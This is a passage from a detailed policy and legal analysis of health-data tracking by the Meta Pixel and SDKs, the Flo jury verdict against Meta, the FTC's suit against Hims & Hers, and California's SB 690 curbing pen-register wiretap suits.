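Researchers usually test home pages, so these counts provide little evidence about the pages that matter most. Bloomberg News looked at registration and login pages in July 2024, a few weeks after Judge Pittman's ruling. It found advertising or analytics trackers on such pages at nine of the ten largest publicly traded insurance, hospital and laboratory companies (reprinted in Claims Journal, 2024). Facebook's trackers could access dates of birth and phone numbers on a site for Cigna's pharmacy unit.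 On websites of CVS units, the analytics company Quantum Metric could read Social Security numbers and passwords. CVS said it had controls to limit or encrypt identifying information before a vendor received it, and Bloomberg's test mainly showed what the trackers could access. Even so, OCR's guidance is strictest for pages that involve logging in, and Pittman had left that part in place.

### How the remaining pixels changed

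Health websites that kept the Meta Pixel now send Meta less data than before. The table gives the share with each setting among health sites that had the pixel and whose settings Ghani and colleagues could read.

| Setting | 2023 (129 archived sites) | 2024 (67 archived sites) | October 2025 (72 live sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Setup, Meta's restricted mode | 15.6% | 34.3% | 73.6% |
| Automatic collection of button clicks | 88.4% | 77.6% | 27.8% |
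| Matching visitors by form details | Declining from a peak in 2021–2022 | 47.8% | 16.7% |
| First-party cookies | Over 99% | Over 99% | 98.6% |

Core Setup removes the extra details that a website attaches to its messages, such as a drug's name, and shortens the page address to the domain. If a patient opens a hospital's page on HIV testing, Meta should learn only that someone visited the hospital's website. Meta officially introduced Core Setup in May 2024, but Ghani and colleagues found it in pixel settings from July 2023, the month of the joint letters. Meta had presumably started building it before the letters.

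The percentage of health sites with Core Setup in the archive doubled between 2023 and 2024, mostly because the archive had settings for half as many sites in 2024. The number of sites with it rose only from about 20 to 23. The 2025 check is better evidence that the increase was real, since 53 of 72 health sites were in the restricted mode, compared with only 7 of 101 popular sites.

Use of advanced matching, which identifies visitors by the details they enter in forms, also declined on health sites while it kept growing on popular ones. In the 2025 check, 12 of the 72 health sites used it to collect email addresses, compared with 69 of the 101 popular sites. Ghani and colleagues print the percentages for the two groups under the wrong column headings. The 16.67% figure must belong to the health sites, because it is a possible share of 72 sites but not of 101. This correction also agrees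 with Kieserman and colleagues, who found in the fall of 2024 that health sites with the pixel collected form details much less often than other sites.

First-party cookies hardly changed at all, and almost every health site with the pixel still used them in 2025.

### What still reaches Meta under Core Setup

On the website of Ohio State University's Wexner Medical Center, the pixel sent Meta a hash of the full page address even in Core Setup, which is supposed to hide which page a patient opened. A hospital's public pages are easy to list, so Meta could hash each page's address and look for a match, as it can with email addresses. Ghani and colleagues show that the pixel sent the hash, but not that Meta used it this way.

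Core Setup also leaves a gap because it applies to one pixel at a time. National Jewish Health, a hospital in Denver, had four Meta pixels on its website in late 2023, and only one of them was in the restricted mode.

Advertisers can also define an audience in advance, such as everyone who opens a page whose address contains a certain word. Of the sites in Core Setup, 92.3% had at least one such rule. Ghani and colleagues report that the health information site Healthline used these rules to track visitors to pages with "infertility" or "urge-incontinence" in the address. If Meta learns that a visitor matched one of these rules, it can infer the page's topic without receiving the address.

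Even when Core Setup works as intended, Meta receives the domain. That may not matter much for a general hospital, but the domain of a fertility clinic or addiction service suggests why someone is visiting.

Meta also has an older filter, which removes particular fields from the pixel's messages. When Ghani and colleagues added a date of birth to the messages from their test site, Meta automatically blocked the field. But the filter works from lists of field names, and websites can give their fields almost any name. For example, search terms entered on a Texas state health department site still reached Meta in a field called "content." Houston Methodist, which had told The Markup that it trusted Facebook to reject health information, had a pixel event named "Low Testosterone Form Submit."

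### Who made the changes, and whom to regulate

Ghani and colleagues attribute the decline in form matching to the bulletin, the joint letters and related enforcement, which may have prompted health websites to turn it off. This is plausible for some sites, but Meta may have turned it off for many others, since automatic matching may be unavailable under Core Setup, according to Search Engine Land's *How to prevent Meta Ads restrictions on health and wellness campaigns*. In 2024, 35 of the 67 health sites did not use form matching and only 23 were in Core Setup, so at least 12 had some other reason. By October 2025, 60 of 72 sites did not use form matching and 53 were in Core Setup, which could account for most of the sites without matching.

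Meta's role is clearer for button clicks. Of the health sites that no longer collected them automatically, 95% were in Core Setup, a mode Meta usually turns on itself. Jon Loomer's *What is Core Setup?* quotes Meta as saying it may do so for websites in sensitive industries such as healthcare. Meta also announced further restrictions on certain categories of websites, starting in January 2025, which probably explain part of the increase in Core Setup between the last archived figures and the live check.

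Websites mostly kept Meta's default settings. Turning off first-party cookies takes several steps. Kieserman and colleagues also found that Meta's setup process invites a website's staff to turn on form matching, then selects all eleven kinds of personal detail by default. The invitation doesn't mention any privacy risk.

This is a strong argument for regulating Meta directly. HIPAA puts the duty on the hospital, and all five of the FTC's health tracking cases from 2023 and 2024 were against companies that had installed trackers. Such a case changes what one company does and perhaps frightens its competitors. Meta can change what thousands of websites send without the sites doing anything, and it could have made the restricted mode the default for health sites years earlier.

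Meta doesn't always know what a website is for. Kieserman and colleagues found that it asked businesses to state their own category without properly explaining why the answer mattered. Meta's instructions also included a suggestion that businesses barred from automatic form matching learn to set up matching by hand, which could defeat the restriction. Meta can also harm businesses by restricting them wrongly. In Digiday's *As health and wellness brands brace for ad restrictions on Meta*, the co-founder of Fulton, which sells orthotics, said she could not find out why Meta had flagged her brand or how to satisfy it.

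Even with Core Setup, the hospital still decides whether to have a pixel on its booking page at all. Removing the pixel stops everything it sends, including the cookies and the domain, so it makes sense to hold the hospital responsible for where it installs the pixel and Meta responsible for its defaults. If regulators pursue only the hospitals, the defaults stay the same for everyone who hasn't read about the lawsuits. If they pursue only Meta, patients have to rely on filters that miss some data, and other companies' trackers stay on the page.

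Bloomberg Government's *State Health Sites Send Private Data to Big Tech* (May 2026) reported that almost all of the 20 state-run health insurance exchanges also had advertising trackers, some of which sent more data than officials realized. Washington's exchange sent applicants' answers about their sex and citizenship to TikTok, along with some data on race that TikTok's tracker had failed to filter out.

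## 2025 and 2026: A jury verdict, a certified class and a new FTC lawsuit

The FTC's health tracking cases of 2023 and 2024 did not target Meta, but private plaintiffs sued the company. On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco found that Meta had violated CIPA by collecting information women entered into Flo, a period-tracking app. Flo had stopped sharing the data more than six years before the verdict.

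### What Flo sent to Meta

Phone apps usually do the work of a tracking pixel with a software development kit (SDK), ready-made code that an outside company supplies and a developer builds into the app. Flo used Facebook's SDK. Judge James Donato of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described how it worked in his *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025), relying mostly on tests by the plaintiffs' expert, computer scientist Serge Egelman.

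Every new user had to complete a short survey. Suppose a woman opened the app and chose "I want to get pregnant":

1. When she tapped "Next," Flo's code logged an event called "R_CHOOSE_GOAL" with the value "GOAL:GET_PREGNANT."
2. Flo's code then triggered Facebook's, which recorded the event and sent it to Meta.
3. The same thing happened after each of the other questions. Meta received her age, but for the questions about her last period and the length of her cycle it learned only whether she knew the answer.
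4. At the end of the survey, Flo displayed a calendar, and Facebook's code sent Meta what Flo had calculated, for example that she was on day 16 of her cycle and past her fertile days.
5. Facebook's code also collected identifiers for her phone, which Meta could match to a Facebook profile. It collected them even if she had no profile.

The cycle day was probably the most revealing item, because anyone who knows that a woman is on day 16 of her cycle can work out roughly when her last period began, even though Meta never received the date she entered.

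### Four and a half years from complaint to verdict

Meta began collecting data from Flo in June 2016, according to PPC Land's *Jury finds Meta violated privacy law collecting health data*. The Wall Street Journal exposed the practice on February 22, 2019. MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds* reported that Flo stopped sharing the data in early 2019. The class action covers the period up to February 28, 2019, six days after the Journal's article.

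The FTC announced its settlement with Flo on January 13, 2021. Flo had to tell users that it had shared their health data and get their permission before sharing it again. The first class action followed on January 29. The short gap suggests that the FTC's case prompted the private one, or at least affected when the lawyers filed it.

The lawsuit then took 54 months to reach a verdict, and most of that time went into deciding who could sue together. The plaintiffs' first request for class certification failed because it involved too many experts and too many disputes about excluding them. Donato certified the classes in May 2025, more than four years after the first complaint. The trial lasted two weeks, and the jury deliberated for about three hours.

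Meta might have avoided the trial with a better-supported argument about timing. These plaintiffs sued 23 months after the Journal's article, well past the one-year limit that had defeated Javier's session replay case. Before the trial, Meta and the other defendants had argued that the one-year period began when the article was published. But that was true only for women who knew or should have known about the article, and the defendants had made no effort to show that many had read it. Meta introduced no evidence at trial to support this defense and withdrew it. If the defense had succeeded, the plaintiffs would have lost the whole case because they took too long to sue.

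### Why the claim against Meta succeeded

Two other CIPA cases had failed earlier in 2025 because of section 631's in-transit requirement. The Flo jury decided a claim under section 632, for which it was enough that Meta's code had recorded confidential answers without the women's consent. The plaintiffs had also sued under section 631, but Donato had refused to certify a class for that claim.

The plaintiffs still had to show that they hadn't consented. In the 2018 case about cancer websites, the Ninth Circuit had accepted Facebook's own terms as consent to tracking on other websites. The Flo jury saw Meta's disclosures but also Flo's promises of confidentiality, and it found no consent.

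Meta mainly argued that it had not intended to collect this information. It had terms of use for the SDK, and its witnesses testified that the company took privacy seriously. This defense has some merit because Meta offered the same code to any developer, the code did nothing until an app triggered it, and Flo chose what to log and what to call it. Pharmatrak had won on similar facts in 2003.

But California's test of intent is easier to meet than the federal "conscious objective" test in that case. Donato told the jury that a recording is also intentional if the person making it knows "to a substantial certainty" that the equipment will record a confidential conversation. The California Supreme Court once explained the limits of this test with the example of a birdwatcher, who commits no offense by accidentally recording two poachers' conversation while taping bird calls.

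Unlike the birdwatcher, Meta received Flo's events for more than two years under names that described their contents. The plaintiffs had evidence that Meta used the data for advertising and machine learning, and they showed the jury that a Meta employee had joked, "May the flow be with you." One joke doesn't prove that the company as a whole understood what it was receiving, and automated systems can process large amounts of data that no employee looks at. However, Meta also struggled to explain why it had not acted sooner. One of its senior engineers avoided questions about whether anything had prevented Meta from introducing in 2015 the protections it introduced in 2019, and Donato did not find his testimony credible.

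Donato denied Meta's requests to overturn the verdict, hold a new trial or break up the class in September 2025.

### What the companies owe

Meta doesn't yet owe a fixed amount. The plaintiffs want $5,000 for each class member, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025). At a hearing on September 30, 2025, their lawyer estimated that about 1.6 million people could claim, for a total of $8 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025) reported that Donato seemed to favor the plaintiffs' plan for handling claims but did not rule. Ten months later, the damages were still only potential, and the title of Dinzeo and Swift (2026), *Meta’s litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion*, gave a lower figure. At $5,000 each, $6 billion would cover 1.2 million people.

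The much larger figure of $190 billion that also circulated after the verdict is far too high. Digital Health's *Meta found liable for using period-tracking data from Flo Health* (2025) attributed it to a report that the class had 38 million members, but the class suing Meta includes only women who lived in California when they entered their data.

Grande (2025) reported in *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions* that by late September 2025 Meta was preparing to appeal. A defendant normally has to wait for a final judgment, including the damages, before appealing a verdict.

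The other defendants settled for a total of $59.5 million. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Flo App's $56 Million Privacy Settlement Gets Early Nod* (2026) put Google's share at $48 million and Flo's at $8 million, which leaves about $3.5 million for Flurry, an analytics company. Flo admitted no wrongdoing. On October 29, 2026, Donato said he would give the settlements final approval, but cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5% and told them they were "taking money out of consumers' pockets" (Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*).

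The settlements come to about $5 before fees for each of the roughly 12 million people they cover, but only those who filed a claim will share the money. Google, which had faced the same section 632 claim as Meta, settled two weeks before the trial for less than 1% of what Meta may owe. Flo's settlement came at a good time for the plaintiffs, because Donato had just warned them of "an insurmountable problem" with their claim under California's medical confidentiality law. The evidence did not show that Flo was a health care provider or that its users were patients as the law defines those terms.

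| Lag in the Flo case | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | June 2016 | February 2019 | 32 |
| Response, FTC | February 2019 | January 2021 | 23 |
| Response, private plaintiffs | February 2019 | January 2021 | 23 |
| Resolution, FTC | January 2021 | January 2021 (settlement announced) | About 0 |
| Resolution, Google, Flo and Flurry | January 2021 | October 2026 (approval announced) | 69 |
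| Resolution, Meta | January 2021 | No final judgment found by early December 2026 | More than 70 |

The discovery lag would be 27 months if it started in November 2016, when the class period begins. Approval of the settlements came 124 months after Meta's first collection, and more than half of that time came after the first lawsuit. For the hypothetical clinics, by contrast, most of the delay came before anyone outside knew about the pixel.

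### Hims & Hers

The FTC's next health tracking case involved Hims, an online clinic that began selling prescription treatments for men in November 2017 and added Hers, for women, a year later. Its customers seek treatment for conditions such as erectile dysfunction, hair loss and depression. The FTC sued the company on July 29, 2026, joined by Utah's consumer protection agency and by Los Angeles County's lawyers, who were acting for the people of California.

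In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), the FTC alleges that Hims promised privacy and then sent health information to Meta, Snap and other advertising platforms. Until at least late August 2023, Hims told homepage visitors that only the medical providers managing their care saw "medical records and sensitive information." Its advertisements described the service as private, and it paid social media personalities who called the service discreet.

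According to the FTC, Hims shared the data by giving Meta and Snap lists of certain customers, much as GoodRx had done with Facebook, and by using tracking tools that automatically reported what visitors did on its websites. These tools included pixels from Meta, Snap and thirteen other companies, such as TikTok, Google and Reddit. Hims also used Meta's Conversions API, which can send the same kind of information to Meta directly from a company's server. This is much harder to discover than a pixel because a researcher who watches the browser's traffic will not see the transfer.

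Hims & Hers denies the claims and has called them "baseless" (Hughes, 2026, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*). No court has ruled on them.

The public version of the complaint redacts when the sharing began, so a discovery lag can't be calculated. Sharing on the company's website could have started no earlier than November 2017. If The Markup's December 2022 test of 50 sites that sold medication counts as the first public evidence about this kind of business, the FTC's response lag was 43 months.

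The FTC sent Hims a formal demand for documents in October 2023 and sued 33 months later. That is almost as long as the time between the exposé of GoodRx and the FTC's case against it. This suggests that an investigation can take up most of the delay before a regulator acts, so the FTC may be working on a case during years when it appears inactive.

But the FTC may not have spent all 33 months on tracking. It says the demand covered potential violations of the FTC Act and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 law on online subscriptions, and mentions it as part of its scrutiny of how Hims enrolled subscribers and let them cancel. Much of the complaint concerns those practices. The FTC alleges that Hims charged people for prescriptions before they could consult anyone about the treatment and hid the cancel button. Investigators may have started with these practices and found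 the pixels later.

California alleges that Hims kept sharing health information until at least May 2024. That would be seven months after the FTC's demand and more than a year after GoodRx and BetterHelp settled very similar charges. If the allegation is true, those settlements had little effect on one of the best-known companies in the same business. The demand emphasized subscriptions, which could explain why it didn't prompt Hims to remove its trackers, but the earlier settlements were public and specifically concerned health data.

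The FTC also made unusual use of the subscription law, which requires a seller to disclose the important terms of a subscription before asking for billing details. The FTC argues that sharing customers' health information with advertisers was one of those terms. Violating the subscription law counts as violating an FTC rule, so the agency can seek money for a first offense. One can reasonably argue that people would want to know about the sharing before they subscribed, but it is less obvious that a data practice is a "term" of a sale in the way that a price or refill date is.

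The companies in the FTC's five earlier cases settled. If Hims keeps fighting, a judge may finally decide whether the FTC's approach to health tracking is correct, but the case could then take years instead of months to resolve.

### The FTC withdraws its 2021 statement

The FTC did not accuse Hims of violating the Health Breach Notification Rule, as the law firm Venable noted in *FTC and States Take Action Against Hims & Hers*. On September 9, 2026, six weeks after suing Hims, the FTC withdrew its 2021 statement that the rule covers health apps and unauthorized sharing.

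The withdrawal has little practical effect because the amended 2024 rule, which made most of the statement binding, still stands. *FTC rescinds policy requiring health apps to notify customers after a breach* (Johnson, 2026) reported the withdrawal, but its headline could mislead app developers. A health app covered by the 2024 rule must still notify its users if it shares their health information without permission.

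In its *Rescission of Policy Statement*, the FTC argued that the statement had "provided minimal benefit" and that the 2024 rule had replaced it. It also cited President Trump's policy of deregulation and its wish to avoid unnecessary guidance. The strongest of these reasons is that the 2024 rule had replaced the statement, because keeping an old interpretation next to a newer binding rule helps nobody. The 2021 dissenters had also wanted the agency to use rulemaking from the start.

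The first reason is less convincing because the FTC relied on the statement's interpretation in its cases against GoodRx and Premom before it amended the rule.

The withdrawal matters most for sharing that happened before the amended rule took effect on July 29, 2024. A case about that sharing would depend on the original rule, and the FTC no longer officially endorses its 2021 reading of that rule. California says the sharing in the Hims case continued through at least May 2024, which falls in this earlier period. That may be one reason the FTC left the rule out of its complaint, although it has not explained the choice.

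The vote to withdraw was unanimous, but the commissioners who had supported the statement were gone. Johnson noted that President Trump had fired Democratic commissioners and that only Republicans remained. The FTC still called the privacy of health information a top priority and cited the Hims lawsuit as evidence. A company that shares health data still has reason to worry about the FTC, especially if it has promised not to share that data.

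### The hospital pixel case and California's regulators

The class action that a patient filed against Meta the day after The Markup's hospital investigation has moved more slowly than the Flo case. In November 2026 a federal judge in California certified four classes of Facebook users who say Meta collected their health information through healthcare providers' websites. Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit* reported that he rejected Meta's arguments that individual questions outweighed the common ones. Certification came about 53 months after the plaintiffs sued in June 2022, almost the same interval as in the Flo case. It doesn't decide whether Meta broke the law.

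Common proof is probably harder here than it was in the Flo case. Everyone who joined Flo answered nearly the same survey, and the same code sent the answers to Meta. Hospitals configured their pixels differently, and a patient who booked an appointment disclosed much more than one who looked up visiting hours. But if each patient had to sue alone, few would find it worthwhile, and a jury might never decide whether Meta is liable for a practice on thousands of websites.

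California regulators have a simpler legal tool. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, requires many businesses to let people opt out of having their personal information sold or shared for targeted advertising. A regulator can visit the website, opt out and check whether the trackers stop. It doesn't have to show that the business broke a promise or intercepted a communication.

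In July 2025, the health information site Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle claims by California's attorney general that it kept sharing data with advertisers about readers who had opted out. The data included titles of articles suggesting that a reader had already been diagnosed. The settlement therefore treated an article's title as sensitive when it was linked to a reader. A year earlier, Judge Pittman had refused to let OCR treat visits to hospitals' pages about illness that way under HIPAA.

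FedEx, which is not a health company, agreed in November 2026 to pay nearly $3 million to the California Privacy Protection Agency, a separate regulator that enforces the same law. Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking* reported the agency's claims that FedEx had shared website visitors' information with advertisers without telling the visitors or letting them opt out. FedEx also agreed to change some of its privacy controls.

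Opt-out rules are easier to enforce than wiretap law, but they protect people less because a business can track everyone who doesn't object. A patient worried about a symptom may not stop to look for a privacy setting.

### New Mexico's $25 billion judgment

State cases can also take many years when they depend on proving what a company told the public. In a New Mexico case that did not concern health trackers, a jury decided in September 2026 that Meta had willfully lied 26 times, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Some of the lies were about Meta's investigation of outside app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz app. On October 21, a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misrepresenting its privacy practices, according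 to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

Newspapers exposed Cambridge Analytica in March 2018, eight years and seven months before the judgment. New Mexico had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, while Meta had argued that nobody had proved any harm and that the right amount was between $345 million and $3.45 billion (Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*).

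## How private wiretap suits multiplied and why California limited them in 2026

While the cases against Meta went on for years, lawyers in California found a kind of privacy suit they could file in large numbers and often settle quickly. It relied on CIPA's pen register provision, section 638.51. Unlike a section 631 claim, it did not require proof that anyone had obtained the contents of a communication.

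### From dialed numbers to IP addresses

In 1979 the US Supreme Court held that police did not conduct a "search" under the Constitution when they used a pen register to log the numbers someone dialed, and Congress responded in 1986 by regulating the devices. California passed its own version in 2015. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators wanted to give police and judges guidance on pen register orders and did not specifically discuss online technology. But the provision applies to "any person" and defines a pen register as a "device or process" that records "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information." Because legislators put it into CIPA, individuals could sue over it.

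The argument for applying it to websites has four steps:

1. When someone opens a web page, her browser sends out an electronic communication.
2. Her IP address is addressing information, because computers use it to route messages to her.
3. A tracker that passes the IP address to an outside company is a process that records this information.
4. The website installed the tracker without a court order or her consent.

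A federal court in Southern California accepted the main idea in 2023, in *Greenley v. Kochava*. The plaintiff alleged that Kochava, a data broker, supplied code to app developers, used it to collect users' locations secretly, and sold the data. The court noted that the statute is specific about the type of data but not about the tool that collects it. Software could therefore qualify, because "a process can take many forms," as quoted by Nelson and Paulding (2026), in *One Claim Down?*

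Later plaintiffs used the same reasoning against much more ordinary tracking. In *Shah v. Fandom* (2024), they alleged that trackers on the video game site GameSpot sent their IP addresses to advertising companies. Fandom replied that every visitor to a website voluntarily discloses an IP address. The court answered that visitors who disclose it to GameSpot have not necessarily agreed to disclose it to anyone else. It recognized Fandom's concern that this reading of the statute could disrupt how the internet works, but said that narrowing the statute was the legislature's job.

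Most state trial judges disagreed. One wrote that a plaintiff suing the lens maker Transitions Optical was "merely describing what happens every time any user accesses any website." This is a good answer if the website itself logs the visitor's IP address, which it needs to send back the page, but it is weaker for advertising trackers, because the page would load without them. Still, loading a font or video from another company also sends that company the visitor's IP address, so the federal reading could cover a lot of harmless code.

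Appeals courts took a long time to settle the question. In early 2026 Judge Breyer, who had also handled the *Javier* session replay case, refused to let a company appeal before final judgment because it had not shown enough disagreement among federal judges, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Settlements also reduced the number of cases that could reach an appeals court.

In August 2026, the California Court of Appeal tentatively ruled in *Variety Media, LLC v. Superior Court* that the pen register provision covers internet communications. But the judges reasoned that a pen register identifies where an outgoing communication is going, while a visitor's IP address shows where it came from. On that reading, most of the suits had relied on data that a pen register does not record.

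Plaintiffs might get around this ruling because Section 638.51 also bans "trap and trace devices," which identify the source of an incoming communication. A visit is an incoming communication to the website. Nelson and Paulding noted in September that the court had not yet issued its final opinion.

### Why small firms settle

In May 2026, Gytahnna Loffgren learned that someone was suing her family's small solar panel company for more than $35,000 over its website. "We were completely blindsided," she told the nonprofit news site CalMatters (2026).

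Suppose a man visits a plumber's website seven times, each visit sends his IP address to an analytics company, and each counts as a violation. He sues for $35,000, at $5,000 per violation, and offers to settle for $10,000. The plumber's lawyer estimates an 80% chance of winning but expects the defense to cost $50,000. With a 20% chance of also owing $35,000, the expected cost of fighting is $57,000. Even if the plumber were certain to win, fighting would cost five times as much as settling, because each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers.

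The plaintiff's lawyer has much lower costs because he or she can reuse the same complaint against other companies. According to the Alliance for Legal Fairness, the business group that sponsored the bill to limit these suits, one Los Angeles lawyer targeted about 40 plumbing, heating and cooling companies around Sacramento. The plaintiff in every case was another lawyer, and neither lawyer was a customer of the companies.

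Larger companies can spend more on a defense, but they also face larger potential damages because they have more visitors. The Los Angeles Times faced billions of dollars in potential damages in a class action over trackers that collected IP addresses. After the court refused to dismiss the case, the newspaper settled for $3.85 million, and the settlement later received final approval (Law360's *LA Times Gets OK For $3.85M Privacy Deal With Web Visitors*). That amount equals the statutory damages for 770 violations. Even a newspaper that thinks the claim is weak can reasonably pay that much to avoid a small risk of losing billions.

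The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2025), which opposed the suits, wrote in July that none of the recent website suits under sections 631 and 638.51 had gone to verdict, though they had cost businesses millions of dollars in settlements.

### The count of 4,000 lawsuits

The Alliance for Legal Fairness told the Assembly committee that businesses had faced about 600 lawsuits when its effort began in early 2025 and 4,000 about 18 months later. These appear to be running totals, so the increase would be about 3,400 suits. The committee quoted the numbers without explaining how the Alliance had counted. News reports and law firms often repeat the Alliance's figures as growth in filings from about 600 to nearly 4,000 after February 2025, when Senator Anna Caballero introduced the bill.

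The Alliance was describing CIPA lawsuits in general, but in August 2026 Caballero's office used almost the same figures for suits under section 638.51 alone (Office of Senator Anna Caballero's *Senator Caballero's SB 690 Passed the California Legislature with bipartisan support*, 2026). *California lawmakers pass SB 690, cutting CIPA tracking lawsuits* (Rijo, 2026) also described them as pen register filings.

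This probably overstates the number of pen register suits. Usama Kahf, a lawyer whose firm has represented more than 300 CIPA defendants, estimated that the pen register provision accounts for about a third of the lawsuits, or about 1,300 of 4,000 (Capitol Weekly's *SB 690: predation or privacy?*, 2026). But the committee thought pen register claims made up most of the surge. Kahf and the committee could be counting differently, since many complaints combine a pen register claim with others.

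Even 1,300 would be far more than the about 80 cases Morrison Foerster had counted in the first wave of session replay suits. A count of court filings also leaves out demand letters, which the Alliance put in the tens of thousands.

### How Senate Bill 690 became narrower

Caballero's original bill would have done much more than stop pen register suits. It exempted any "commercial business purpose" from CIPA's main bans, including the bans on wiretapping and recording confidential conversations. The exemption covered data processing that served a company's operations and any processing that consumers could opt out of under the California Consumer Privacy Act. It also applied to criminal liability and was not limited to websites. A company with a business reason to secretly record a private conversation could have argued that CIPA no longer applied.

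The Senate passed this version 35–0 on June 3, 2025. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned in a joint statement with the ACLU's California arm and consumer groups that it would let companies spy on people's immigration status and health care. At a hearing in July, Caballero pointed to people who had each filed more than a hundred suits, but she offered to postpone the bill until 2026 to address privacy concerns (National Law Review).

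A year later, the Assembly committee called the exemption "too blunt," and Caballero agreed to limit the bill to pen register claims. Both houses passed the narrower version on August 28, 2026, with no votes against it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30 and urged legislators to restrict more kinds of website tracking claims, according to Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits*. In *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* (2026), Pan, Kiefer and Landis took him to mean claims under section 631.

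### What the new law does

The law changes who can sue but not which tracking is legal. The table shows how the enacted text, as reproduced by GovBuddy, applies from January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect.

| Claim | Who may sue | Pending private suits |
|---|---|---|
| Pen register claim over a private company's website or app | Only the attorney general | Barred if filed on or after January 1, 2025 |
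| Pen register claim against a public agency, or over conduct that is not online | Injured individuals | Not affected |
| Claims under sections 631, 632 and 632.7 | Injured individuals | Not affected |

The retroactive part covers only suits filed within two years before the law takes effect, so a pen register suit from 2024 that is still pending seems able to continue. The law also protects only a "private actor," so it doesn't seem to help public agencies. Caballero had said that these agencies should be able to run their websites without fear of costly suits, and the Alliance had listed Los Angeles's transit authority among the victims.

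The law does not affect the Flo verdict, which came under section 632 in a case filed in 2021. The attorney general can seek the same $5,000 per violation that private plaintiffs could.

Plaintiffs' lawyers have already started changing their claims. Pan and colleagues reported that new complaints and demand letters rely on section 631, the federal Wiretap Act, a state computer crime law and fraud. Some of the fraud claims concern cookie banners that allegedly keep tracking visitors who click "reject." A business that added a banner because of earlier CIPA suits may now be sued over the banner. These claims target misconduct better than many pen register suits do, because a website that tracks visitors after they click "reject" has ignored a clear refusal and broken a promise.

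### Small businesses, Meta and the attorney general

CalMatters reported on small businesses' complaints and the lobbying behind the bill. Jim Monagle, a lawyer who defends healthcare companies, called the suits "modern ambulance chasing" and said that, unlike an ambulance chaser's clients, the plaintiffs had not been hurt. Supporters of the bill also pointed out that groups opposing it used similar analytics on their own websites.

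Opponents of the bill, such as the ACLU and the National Consumer Law Center, argued that large technology companies had used businesses like Loffgren's to win protection for themselves. Meta, Amazon, Google and X all supported the bill. Andrew Kingman, a lawyer and lobbyist, founded the Alliance in 2024 to change CIPA. The Alliance searched court records for small businesses that plaintiffs had sued, recruited owners to testify, and spent more than $234,000 on lobbying for the bill in two quarters of 2026. Kingman is also general counsel of an industry coalition whose backers include Meta, Amazon and Google. He declined to comment on the record about whether the Alliance was a front for these companies.

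The lobbying explains why the first bill was so broad, but it is a weaker objection to the final version, which left section 632, the source of Meta's largest known risk under CIPA, alone. Some opponents, including the Tech Oversight Project, withdrew their opposition after the bill changed. Hayley Tsukayama of EFF still disliked taking away anyone's right to sue over privacy and worried that larger rollbacks would follow. Newsom's request makes that concern more plausible.

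Opponents also doubted that the attorney general could replace private plaintiffs. An analysis for another Assembly committee warned that the office lacks the staff to police every website in California. The Alliance unintentionally supported this point when it told legislators that the attorney general had never enforced CIPA against online activity. The California Consumer Privacy Act won't fully replace private wiretap suits either, since it exempts many small businesses and doesn't let individuals sue over routine tracking.

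The privacy committee thought people would lose little because they could still sue over secret surveillance under other laws. That is probably true for someone whose only complaint is that a plumber's website shared her IP address, but it is less convincing for the plaintiff in *Greenley*. Courts have held that a person's location is not the "contents" of a communication, so section 631 doesn't cover it, even though it can reveal a visit to an addiction clinic. An app user in the same position would now have to find another law to sue under.

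The legislature could have continued to allow private suits over sensitive data such as location while barring those over IP addresses alone. The Consumer Federation of California proposed a different compromise, based on earlier changes that curbed abusive disability access suits. Its director said the bill's supporters had rejected the proposal.

### Speed and aim

The pen register suits multiplied only after courts had accepted the theory. Trackers were already common when California passed the provision in 2015, but *Greenley* was decided eight years later. After that, lawyers could copy a complaint from one case to the next, and they could find defendants by opening a website and seeing which trackers loaded, without an investigation like The Markup's.

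This also explains why the suits were poorly targeted. A hospital's booking page and a plumber's home page can both send an IP address to an outside company, and the provision sets the same $5,000 in damages for each. A lawyer who wants quick settlements has no reason to sue the hospital rather than the plumber. Cases about intimate health data, such as those over Flo and hospital pixels, took much longer.

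Suits over health data can also pay patients very little. The Alliance cited an analysis of 64 healthcare class actions under CIPA in which lawyers' fees averaged more than $2 million per case and class members received an average of $17.67 each. The Alliance had an obvious interest in choosing these figures. Still, such small payments make the suits harder to defend as compensation for patients, though a suit can still be useful if it persuades other hospitals to remove their trackers.

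CIPA lost a lot of political support because of the pen register suits. Nearly 300 organizations and businesses, including health centers and food producers, backed the bill. Even the committee that insisted on narrowing the bill called the pen register provision a "poster child for abusive lawsuits." The same committee defended sections 631 and 632 as protection against serious intrusions, and its main example for section 632 was the Flo case.

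## Call recording: from a 1967 statute to lawsuits over AI transcription

With pixels and session replay, judges had to decide whether wiretap laws from the 1960s covered software that didn't exist when the laws were passed. Call recording should have been simpler. California's legislators passed CIPA in 1967 because they were worried about new devices for overhearing and recording private conversations. Section 632 required everyone's consent to recording long before companies routinely recorded their customers. If having a law in place makes enforcement faster, the effect should appear in call recording.

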